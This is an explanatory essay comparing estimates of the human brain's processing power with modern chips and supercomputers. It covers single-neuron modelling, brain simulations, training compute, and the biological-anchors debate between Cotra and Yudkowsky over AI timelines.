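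Carlsmith looked only briefly at communication. The AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated how much data moves around the brain and thought a V100 chip could do at least as well, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike at a synapse as one step through a network and found that the brain takes about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second measured on a standard test. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

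The ratio of processing speed to performance on the network test depends on how engineers build supercomputers. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, peak processing speed triples every two years, while the speed of links between chips increases only by a factor of 1.4. If performance on the network test follows the links, the ratio doubles about every two years. Repeating AI Impacts' calculation with newer machines would then give a higher estimate for the same brain.

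### The estimates beside today's machines

Most recent papers take their figure from this earlier work. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ from the literature and uses 10¹⁶ as a convenient unit. Their agreement with older estimates is therefore not independent confirmation.

The table converts every figure into a number of H100 chips, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic. It treats instructions, calculations and FLOPs as equivalent and assumes the chips run at full speed.

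| Estimate or machine | Operations per second | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| Bostrom, upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Kurzweil, doing what brain regions do | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| Kurzweil, emulation | 10¹⁹ | 10,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
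| Sandberg and Bostrom, single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |
| Carlsmith, mechanisms | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Carlsmith, image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 300 |
| Carlsmith, retina networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 10 to 100,000 |
| Carlsmith, energy limit | 7 × 10²¹ | 7 million |
| AI Impacts, communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10 to 300 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 90 to 1,700 |
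| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 10 |
| **Machine:** Nvidia V100 (2017) | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
| **Machine:** Nvidia H100 (2022) | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| **Machine:** Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| **Machine:** Fugaku supercomputer (2020) | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 400 |
| **Machine:** El Capitan supercomputer (2024) | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1,700 |
| **Machine:** Colossus, first 100,000 chips (2024) | 10²⁰ | 100,000 |

The two supercomputers' figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more hardware per operation than the chips' 16-bit arithmetic.

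One H100 reaches the figure that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Colossus reaches every estimate except the energy limit and the two for emulating the brain's chemistry. Raising an estimate by a factor of ten, or even a thousand, therefore no longer means that existing machines can't match the brain in operations per second.

### What counts as an operation

The numbers in the table don't all measure the same thing. Many of the instructions Moravec counts only move data, as do four of the six instructions a computer uses to calculate a(b + c). Bostrom counts a 5-bit signal as five operations, whereas Carlsmith would count one addition. These differences change the result by a factor of less than ten.

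Whether to count idle synapses makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive. Many simulations update every synapse at each time step, which with one-millisecond steps takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, at least a thousand times the number of spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues find that updating a synapse only when a spike arrives reduces the computing by orders of magnitude. The higher figure therefore reflects how the simulation is programmed more than what the brain does.

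Carlsmith also tried his own method on a computer chip, the V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The V100 does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

Counting synapses could exaggerate the brain's power in the same way. In some recordings, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons follows only about ten underlying variables. A program that tracked those variables directly would need far fewer operations. Moravec hoped to do roughly this with his groups of a thousand neurons.

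The chip example doesn't show that the true figure for the brain is lower. Engineers know which of a chip's details matter, but nobody knows this for the brain, and a model that leaves out something essential won't work however fast it runs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The obstacle can't be computing power, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single modern graphics processor could run such a model. Researchers instead lack data on how the cells behave.

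### Enough or required

Carlsmith's figures, like the number of bricks in his bridge example, are estimates of what would be enough. The minimum may be much lower. The 70-billion-weight language model in the earlier example does 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. To write two words a second, the speed of an advanced typist, it needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, less than a twentieth of the 10¹³ at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Evidently, much less than 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for the writing tasks that such a model does as well as a person. The comparison doesn't show how much would be enough for the tasks it fails.

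If the estimate leaves out a biological process, copying the brain would take more computation than estimated, but doing the brain's tasks might not. Christiano expects, though, that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. For those tasks, a higher estimate of the brain's computation would also raise the estimate of the minimum needed to do them. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim.

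Carlsmith asks only how much processing power would be enough to match the brain, so his estimates don't assume that the brain works like a computer. He can say this to critics who object that the brain is parallel, analogue, noisy and clockless. But such differences could still make his estimates too low, because they can increase the computation needed to imitate the brain. For example, an analogue circuit can add two signals by joining two wires, while a digital chip needs many transistors to do the same. If the brain relied heavily on physical shortcuts that take a lot of computation to simulate, one FLOP per spike would be far too little. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but finds the reasons for a lower figure stronger.

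### What FLOP/s leaves out

Moravec thought that memory would keep pace with processing power. Throughout the history of computing, machines had had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and his estimates for the brain, 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS, had the same ratio. He took this as further support, although the match depended on his guess that a synapse stores one byte.

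The pattern no longer holds. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan is 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times more memory. El Capitan has about a three-hundredth of a byte of memory for each operation per second, and an H100 has less than a ten-thousandth.

Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store his simulated brain's synapses, so his program had to regenerate its anatomy at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips, not processing power, are now the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain.

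In the simplest version of Carlsmith's model, with one FLOP per spike and one byte per synapse, the number of H100 GPUs needed depends heavily on whether the measure is arithmetic, memory bandwidth or memory capacity. The arithmetic requires 0.01 to 1 H100. Fetching a byte for every spike requires the bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s, and storing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes requires the memory of 1,250 to 12,500.

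A forecast that counts only FLOP/s could therefore underestimate the hardware's cost by a factor of more than a thousand. But the memory figure assumes that a machine needs one byte per synapse, and a person's tasks may depend on far less stored information. A language model with a trillion one-byte weights fits on 13 H100s.

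## How much a single neuron computes

At the low end of Carlsmith's range, each spike that reaches a synapse counts as one addition, which treats a neuron as a simple adder. Many critics think real neurons do far more. If they are right, the estimates could be too low by several factors of ten.

Each branch of a neuron's dendrites can process its inputs before passing anything on. *Local processors*, a review of research on dendrites and AI, explains that when enough synapses on a dendrite are active in the right place and at the right time, ion channels open and the dendrite produces its own spike, larger than the sum of the separate inputs. The old view of dendrites as passive cables that carry signals to the cell body, where the signals add up, is therefore incomplete. That view fitted the simple picture of the neuron that dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described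 it as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, as Quanta Magazine recounts.

### Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹

Chatham didn't choose an update frequency, so turning his 225 million billion interactions into a rate requires assuming how often a model updates each one. At one FLOP per update, updating once a second takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, slightly above Carlsmith's range, and updating once a millisecond takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

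The AI researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), in *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, did produce a rate. He compared the neuron to a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies small filters to an image to detect patterns. Because of dendritic spikes, he argued, a single neuron resembles a whole network of this kind. His estimate multiplies six numbers:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ |
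| Updates per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 |
| Recent time steps that matter for each synapse | 5 |
| Dendrite branches per neuron (50 dendrites × 5 branches) | 250 |
| Recent time steps that matter for each branch | 5 |
| **FLOP/s** | **1.075 × 10²¹** |

Dettmers's estimate includes time steps because electric charge lingers in a neuron, so inputs from a moment ago still have an effect. People need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object reliably, which is 2.4 to 6 frames of ordinary video, and Dettmers chose 5 steps. That choice fits poorly with the estimate's rate of 200 updates per second, because five video frames last 167 milliseconds and five updates last only 25.

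Dettmers called the total a lower bound because it leaves out glia, gene regulation and most of the chemistry inside the cell. He concluded that a technological singularity, in which machines overtake human intelligence and progress accelerates uncontrollably, was unlikely this century. About a million H100 chips running at their rated speed would now match his figure, roughly ten times as many as in the first stage of Colossus. Dettmers would not accept that conversion, because he argued that slow links between chips keep large machines far below their rated speed.

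Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, replied that the calculation counts work that nobody needs to do. Multiplying synapses by branches means a separate operation for every possible pair, or 2.5 million pairs per neuron. But each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the synapses on each branch and then combine the branches, which takes about

10,000 + 250 = 10,250 operations

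instead of 2.5 million. The program doesn't have to go back over the last five time steps either. It can keep a running value for each part of the cell and update it:

new value = fading factor × old value + new input

One multiplication and one addition then account for all past input. Most synapses have received no spike for hundreds of milliseconds, so the program can usually skip them.

Byrnes puts the combined reduction at about 50,000-fold, which would lower Dettmers's total to 2 × 10¹⁶. He cautions that this is not his own estimate, because he was only arguing against 10²¹. In December 2025 he added that he was more confident in the argument than ever, although he no longer endorsed many details in the post's opening section. Dettmers hadn't changed his mind by 2021 either, and had gone on to say that human-level AI would be physically impossible on classical computers.

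Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange. He accepts that dendritic spikes occur and asks only how a sensible program would calculate them, so his objection doesn't depend on neurons being simple.

Another problem with Dettmers's estimate is that he attributes almost all of the computing to the cerebellum, while the rest of the brain carries out almost all the important functions. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum. Her movement and speech were impaired, but she could walk and hold a conversation. If Dettmers is right about the cerebellum, most of the operations in his total can't be necessary for most of what people do.

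### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded signals from the dendrites of human neurons, using brain tissue surgically removed from epilepsy patients. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* reports that they found the same signals in tissue from tumour patients. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, count these among the first recordings of their kind. Most of what neuroscientists knew about dendrites had come from rats and other animals.

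Gidon's team found a new type of calcium spike. It was largest when the input only just reached the threshold, and it shrank as the input grew stronger. Suppose two groups of synapses, A and B, connect to the same dendrite, and either group alone is enough to reach the threshold:

| A | B | Total input | Dendrite's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | None |
| On | Off | 1 | Strong |
| Off | On | 1 | Strong |
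| On | On | 2 | Weak |

This is the "exclusive or" function, or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. A simple artificial neuron can't compute it. It turns on when w₁A + w₂B is greater than a threshold θ. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It has to turn on for A alone and for B alone, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed θ. But then their sum also exceeds θ, and the neuron turns on when A and B are both active. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* notes that the earliest artificial networks failed at XOR for this reason, and that people long thought it required a more complex network.

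Gidon and colleagues recorded the spikes in real cells but demonstrated XOR in a computer model, as *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* notes. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* describes a later simulation in which the response rose and then fell only after the researchers added calcium channels to the dendrite. No one yet knows whether the human brain uses these spikes to compute XOR during any activity.

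If they do, one biological neuron can do something that one simple artificial neuron can't. That is an interesting fact about neurons, but it hardly changes the operation count. A computer can get XOR from

A + B − 2AB

which takes four FLOPs.

The same goes for dendritic spikes in general. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, the main type in the cortex, takes a network of at least two layers. The first layer represents the dendrites and the second the cell body. In the models that *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reviews, a human neuron can produce about 25 independent dendritic spikes, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. A program would still add up each incoming spike once, then do 25 small extra calculations. At 10 FLOPs each,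 repeated every millisecond, these come to 250,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which is within the range of up to a million that Carlsmith already allows.

### Imitating one cortical neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained artificial networks to imitate one neuron and measured how large the networks had to be. The neuron was a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. Each network received the same input spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the cell's voltage and when it would fire.

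The size of the artificial network needed to imitate a neuron depended heavily on what the simulated cell contained. A single artificial unit could imitate the simplest kind of model neuron, which has no dendrites. Imitating a detailed cell with ordinary synapses took a network with one hidden layer. When the cell also had NMDA receptors, Beniaguev and colleagues needed seven layers. These receptors open fully only if the voltage around them is already raised, so nearby active synapses strengthen each other's effect.

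Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that an artificial neural network needs five to eight layers, usually with about 1,000 artificial neurons in total, to imitate a single biological neuron with 99% accuracy. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University, puts the number of artificial neurons at 600 to 900.

The 99% figure means that, given one millisecond with a spike and one without, the network assigned a higher spike probability to the one with the spike about 99% of the time. This is a stricter measure than the share of milliseconds predicted correctly. A neuron that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time.

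Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) drew on this to suggest thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks in their own right. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. If each takes part in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating one neuron takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and imitating 10¹¹ neurons takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate, which comes from an experiment, is higher than Dettmers's.

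But the size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on how well its design suits the task. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* trained its own four-layer version of the network with 31 million parameters, a size due mainly to using time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. The ELM model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) keeps a set of values that fade at different speeds, and one version first adds up the inputs on each branch. These are more or less the two shortcuts that Byrnes had proposed. With 8,104 parameters, the model accurately predicted the output of a simulated cell of the same type.

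| Way of modelling a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| ELM with branches | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Carlsmith's high allowance for firing decisions | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |

A better design cut the computation required by a factor of more than a thousand in two years. The lower figure is still 16 times Carlsmith's high allowance, so critics can fairly say that his range is too low if a machine has to reproduce every neuron this closely. But applying that figure to every neuron would overestimate the whole brain's computation. By Dettmers's own count, 50 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum, very different from large pyramidal cells, with about four dendrites and 15 inputs each.

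The forum post *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* suggests that brains are also inefficient at imitating computers. If a person takes ten seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers, it would take 10¹⁵ people to keep up with one V100 chip, but nobody concludes that the chip has the processing power of 10¹⁵ brains.

The experiment measures how much computation it takes to copy a neuron's output to the millisecond, whatever its input, but not how much of that output the brain relies on, which ELSC leaves to future work. Carlsmith counts only the computation that matters for doing tasks, and Moravec's programs would replace whole groups of neurons, however complicated each cell is.

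The critics would have a much stronger case if networks of complex neurons could do things that ordinary networks can't do with the same amount of computing. Researchers have begun to test this. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks built to study such trade-offs, for example with a main layer of 1,024 ELM neurons.

### Glia and chemical signals

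Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* records that Carlsmith sorted the brain's processes into four categories: ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, "alternative" signalling, and unknowns. He put glia under "alternative" signalling, along with the weak effects that neurons' electric fields have on their neighbours.

Glia take part in processing information. In 2019, Yu Mu and colleagues put zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. After a while the fish gave up. The researchers found that a signal in glia called astrocytes built up with each failed attempt and eventually stopped the swimming. When they disabled the astrocytes, the fish kept swimming.

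Glia add little to estimates of FLOP/s because they work slowly, over many seconds. If the brain's roughly 10¹¹ glia each needed 1,000 FLOPs ten times a second, they would add 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. That allowance per cell is a guess, but a generous one for cells this slow. AI Impacts, in *Scale of the Human Brain*, knows of no serious suggestion that any cells other than neurons and glia matter for the brain's computing.

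Dettmers thinks the chemistry inside a neuron adds many orders of magnitude to its computation. A cell contains about 10 billion proteins, and a signal at a synapse can set off a chain of reactions among them that strengthens the synapse or switches on a gene. Simulating this chemistry would add many orders of magnitude if a machine had to track every molecule. At one FLOP per protein per second, 86 billion neurons come to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But Dettmers also says that this machinery mostly serves demands that change over minutes to hours. A program that models only the result, such as a stronger synapse, can update one number occasionally.

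Byrnes uses rhythms as an example of how misleading biological complexity can be. Brains produce regular rhythms with circuits so intricate that they have stumped generations of neuroscientists, while a programmer can produce one with a single line of code that calls a sine function. But this simplification requires knowing that the circuit's job is to keep a rhythm, and nobody yet knows what most of the chemistry in a neuron is for.

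### The worm with 302 neurons

Simulations of whole nervous systems test whether the simple picture of neurons leaves out something essential. The worm *C. elegans* is the usual example of a failure, because its wiring has been completely mapped but no model yet reproduces everything it does.

Part of the reason is chemical. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded which other neurons responded. The signals often didn't travel as the wiring map predicted. Some neurons influenced others without a synapse between them, by releasing small proteins that drift through the tissue. A model built from the map alone leaves out these signals, however detailed its dendrites are.

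In 2024, a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence made the most complete attempt so far. The team simulated 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in detail, connected them to a simulated body, and adjusted the connections until the neurons' activity resembled recordings from real worms. The virtual worm moved towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. But finding food is only one of the worm's behaviours, and the model leaves out more than half of its neurons.

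### Flies, mice and human-sized networks

A much simpler model has given better results for the fruit fly. In 2024, an international project finished mapping an adult fly's brain, with 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Scientific American's *The brain, solved*. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a working model the same year. All the model's neurons have the same electrical properties. Each one adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires at a threshold. The strength of a connection is just its number of synapses, with a sign for whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron.

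When Shiu's team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which cells along the way were necessary, and most of the predictions the team checked in living flies were right. The model's neurons do little more than add up their inputs, but that was enough to trace the path from taste to movement.

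The model leaves out the shape of neurons, drifting chemical signals, spontaneous activity and learning. Its successes also come from a few fairly direct circuits for feeding and grooming. They show that some circuits can be modeled without dendritic detail, but others may still need it.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used a method from AI to fill in missing values. They gave simple artificial neurons the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the network to detect movement in videos. Individual units then behaved much like the matching cells had in 26 earlier studies. In this case, the researchers could infer a good deal about the cells from the wiring and the task, without measuring each cell.

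Simulations of larger brains are more impressive as computing than as biology. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its neurons have branching dendrites with their own electrical behaviour, so the simulation includes much of the detail that critics want. Simulating one second of activity took about half a minute. But the simulated cortex has no body and doesn't learn, so it isn't expected to perform tasks such as finding its way through a maze.

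A group at the Jülich research centre in Germany reported in late 2025 that the supercomputer JUPITER could run a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The simulated neurons are very simple. Because there is no map of the human brain's connections, the network matches the cortex only in size and average wiring, and doesn't contain any particular person's memories or skills.

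| Model | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (2024) | Zigzag movement towards food | More than half the neurons; most behaviour |
| Fly brain (2024) | Which neurons take part in feeding and grooming | Cell shape, drifting chemicals, learning |
| Fly vision (2024) | Responses of single cells to movement | The rest of the brain |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | Electrical activity in branching neurons | Body, learning, behaviour |
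| Human-sized network (2025) | Number of neurons and synapses | Real wiring, cell detail, behaviour |

Models with more detailed neurons have not shown more lifelike behaviour. The fly model has the simplest neurons, but its predictions are the best tested because it draws on a complete map and decades of experiments on flies. Researchers trying to understand a brain are shorter of measurements than of computing power.

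Dettmers gives a good reason not to conclude that human-level AI is very far off just because nobody can properly simulate the worm's 302 neurons. He calls brain simulations unreliable evidence about AI because they reproduce patterns of activity and not abilities such as recognising objects. He was criticising optimists who expected AI to follow from bigger simulations, but his argument applies equally to pessimists who cite the worm. A worm simulation has to find the worm's actual connection strengths, few of which have ever been measured. An AI developer can use any weights that do the task, and training can find them without anyone knowing what a neuron does.

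## From processing power to ability: software, training and the record of forecasts

Training can find working weights without a theory of the neuron, but it takes data and a great deal of computing. The processing-power assumption, that matching the brain's speed means reaching or nearly reaching human-level AI, does not account for these requirements.

### The software objection

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in 2000 that software doesn't improve the way chips do. Processors had become thousands of times faster, but large programs were still unreliable and hard to change. Faster chips therefore gave no reason to expect that anyone would manage to program a mind.

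Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves developed the objection in a 2011 essay against Kurzweil. They argued that nobody can program human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of how people think, and that progress towards that understanding slows because each discovery about the brain uncovers more complexity. They called this the "complexity brake" and expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

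Carlsmith notes that Kurzweil gave software a whole chapter of his 2005 book. His plan was to copy the brain's methods region by region as brain scanning improved. In his answer to Allen, Kurzweil added that the brain's basic design can't be as complicated as it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. This argument is weak because a genome only builds a brain inside a living cell that already contains a lot of machinery, so the genome's length alone doesn't measure the complexity of the design.

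Moravec replied that researchers need enough computer power to find out which software works. When Hanson pressed him on the point, he answered that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". The computers available to AI researchers ran at about a million instructions per second and, by Moravec's account, stayed at that speed for decades, getting cheaper but not faster. Researchers can't test an idea that needs a thousand times more power than they have.

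Moravec had also noticed that with more processing power, programs could learn what people had previously programmed by hand. At 10 million instructions per second, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best ones learned everything from examples.

The history of neural networks supports him. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, points out that researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades before there was enough computing to make them competitive. A 1970s machine performing a million operations per second would take 39 hours to produce one token with the 70-billion-weight language model from the earlier examples. That doesn't strictly refute McCarthy's view that the computers of his day were sufficient, since a far cleverer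 program might exist, but nobody has found one in fifty years.

Allen and Greaves were wrong about what software requires. Language models write working code and explain tax law, though their developers have no deep scientific theory of thought. The objection still holds in part, because a machine needs the right software and speed alone doesn't provide it. But developers can now get much of that software by using computing power for training.

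### From running a mind to training one

Carlsmith describes training as a way of turning computation, data and other resources into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. Training a system takes far more computation than using it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself during training.

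So a forecaster who compares only operations per second has compared the wrong thing. The better question is how many operations it takes in total to produce a mind. For a person, the simplest answer multiplies the brain's processing power by the time it takes to grow up:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith thinks this rate is probably enough to match the brain, and 10⁹ seconds is just under 32 years. A single H100 chip at full speed would also take that long. The 100,000 chips in the first stage of Colossus would take less than three hours, or about seven at a more realistic 40% of full speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the seven-hour run would cost about $1.4 million.

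Companies now spend much more than this on a single model. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of GPT-4 and Grok 4, whose developers haven't published it.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The right-hand column is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's processing power. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime, which is still less than Grok 4's training compute. Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s gives 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

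On the central estimate, training runs passed a human lifetime's worth of computation in about 2022 without producing human-level AI. Even small models now come close to that amount. Nvidia used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train its 12-billion-weight model in 4-bit arithmetic, and the model is far less capable than an educated adult.

One can defend the comparison on the grounds that 10²⁴ operations cover only one person's learning. Thirty years of learning might produce a nurse or a tax accountant, but hardly both. Human-level AI has to do the tasks of both, so perhaps it should be allowed hundreds of lifetimes of computation, like the 500 used to train Grok 4. This helps explain why language models know so much about so many subjects, but not why they lack abilities that all 500 people would have, such as learning a job over several months and retaining what they learned.

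A person also starts life with a brain shaped by evolution, and the multiplication leaves out evolution's contribution. Including it requires estimating how much computation evolution took.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried to take all this into account in a 2020 draft report. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This differs from human-level AI, but she had in mind a single trained model that people could run in many copies, and most of her readers treated the arrival dates of the two as close.

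She asked how many operations it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and when some project would be able to afford that many. For the training cost she used six comparisons with biology, the "biological anchors", and gave each a weight according to how plausible she found it. These are the figures in Epoch AI's summary:

| Anchor | What it takes as the cost of training | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
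|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from brief examples | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, longer examples | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, very long examples | 10³⁷ | 20% |
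| Evolution | All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that all six were far too low.

Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ that simple multiplication gives. She raised it because the things people build are usually less efficient than their counterparts in nature. A much lower figure would also have implied that a training run like the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had a good chance of producing transformative AI, and it obviously hadn't.

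For the evolution anchor, Cotra took the average animal to have a nervous system like a tiny worm's and put about 10²¹ of them alive at any time. If each does 10⁴ FLOP/s, then over the 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds or so since neurons appeared the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

which is close to her figure. People often treat this as a ceiling, on the grounds that one could always rerun evolution. It isn't quite one, because the sum covers only the animals' nervous systems. A rerun would also have to simulate the world they lived in.

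Most of the weight is on the neural-network anchors, which assume a machine that does about as much computing per "subjective second" as a brain does in a second. A subjective second is the time the machine takes to take in as much data as a person does in one second. The total computing needed for training then depends on the horizon, Cotra's term for how long the machine has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to its weights was an improvement. If the machine does 10¹⁵ FLOP per subjective second and needs 10¹³ examples, training takes 10²⁸ FLOP when one second is enough to judge each example, and 10³⁴ FLOP when judging takes a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra regarded the horizon as the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

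She estimated when someone could afford the computing required. She assumed that better methods would halve the amount needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

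### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about human-level AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The essay is a series of arguments with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, though Yudkowsky made up most of what Moravec and Open Philanthropy say in it. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first of these on a graph, but they have no graph of the other two, and he thinks they can learn almost nothing about either from the brain.

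Yudkowsky compares computation to electricity. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He says they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation looks reasonable only because people know so little about how either uses it. He applied the same argument to evolution, since engineers don't search for designs the way natural selection does.

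Cotra's colleagues at Open Philanthropy replied that computing power isn't like electricity in this respect. AI systems had kept improving as developers used more computing power, across many orders of magnitude, whereas nobody has found that a model gets smarter when its chips waste more electricity. They also thought that machines had begun to show roughly insect-like abilities at about the point where they had an insect's computing power. Yudkowsky had used small animals to argue the opposite, because supercomputers couldn't match a spider's agility and vision even though, by this reasoning, they should have far surpassed spiders. This comparison is hard to score as a test of the anchors because the result depends on which of the spider's abilities one picks.

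The better reply was that Cotra hadn't tried to predict how people would build the machine. She wrote that once training a huge network by brute force becomes affordable, somebody will do it that way or in some cheaper way. On this reading, the anchors give a rough latest date, which a new method would only bring forward. Yudkowsky answered that this works only if brute force works at all, which he doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up version of the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

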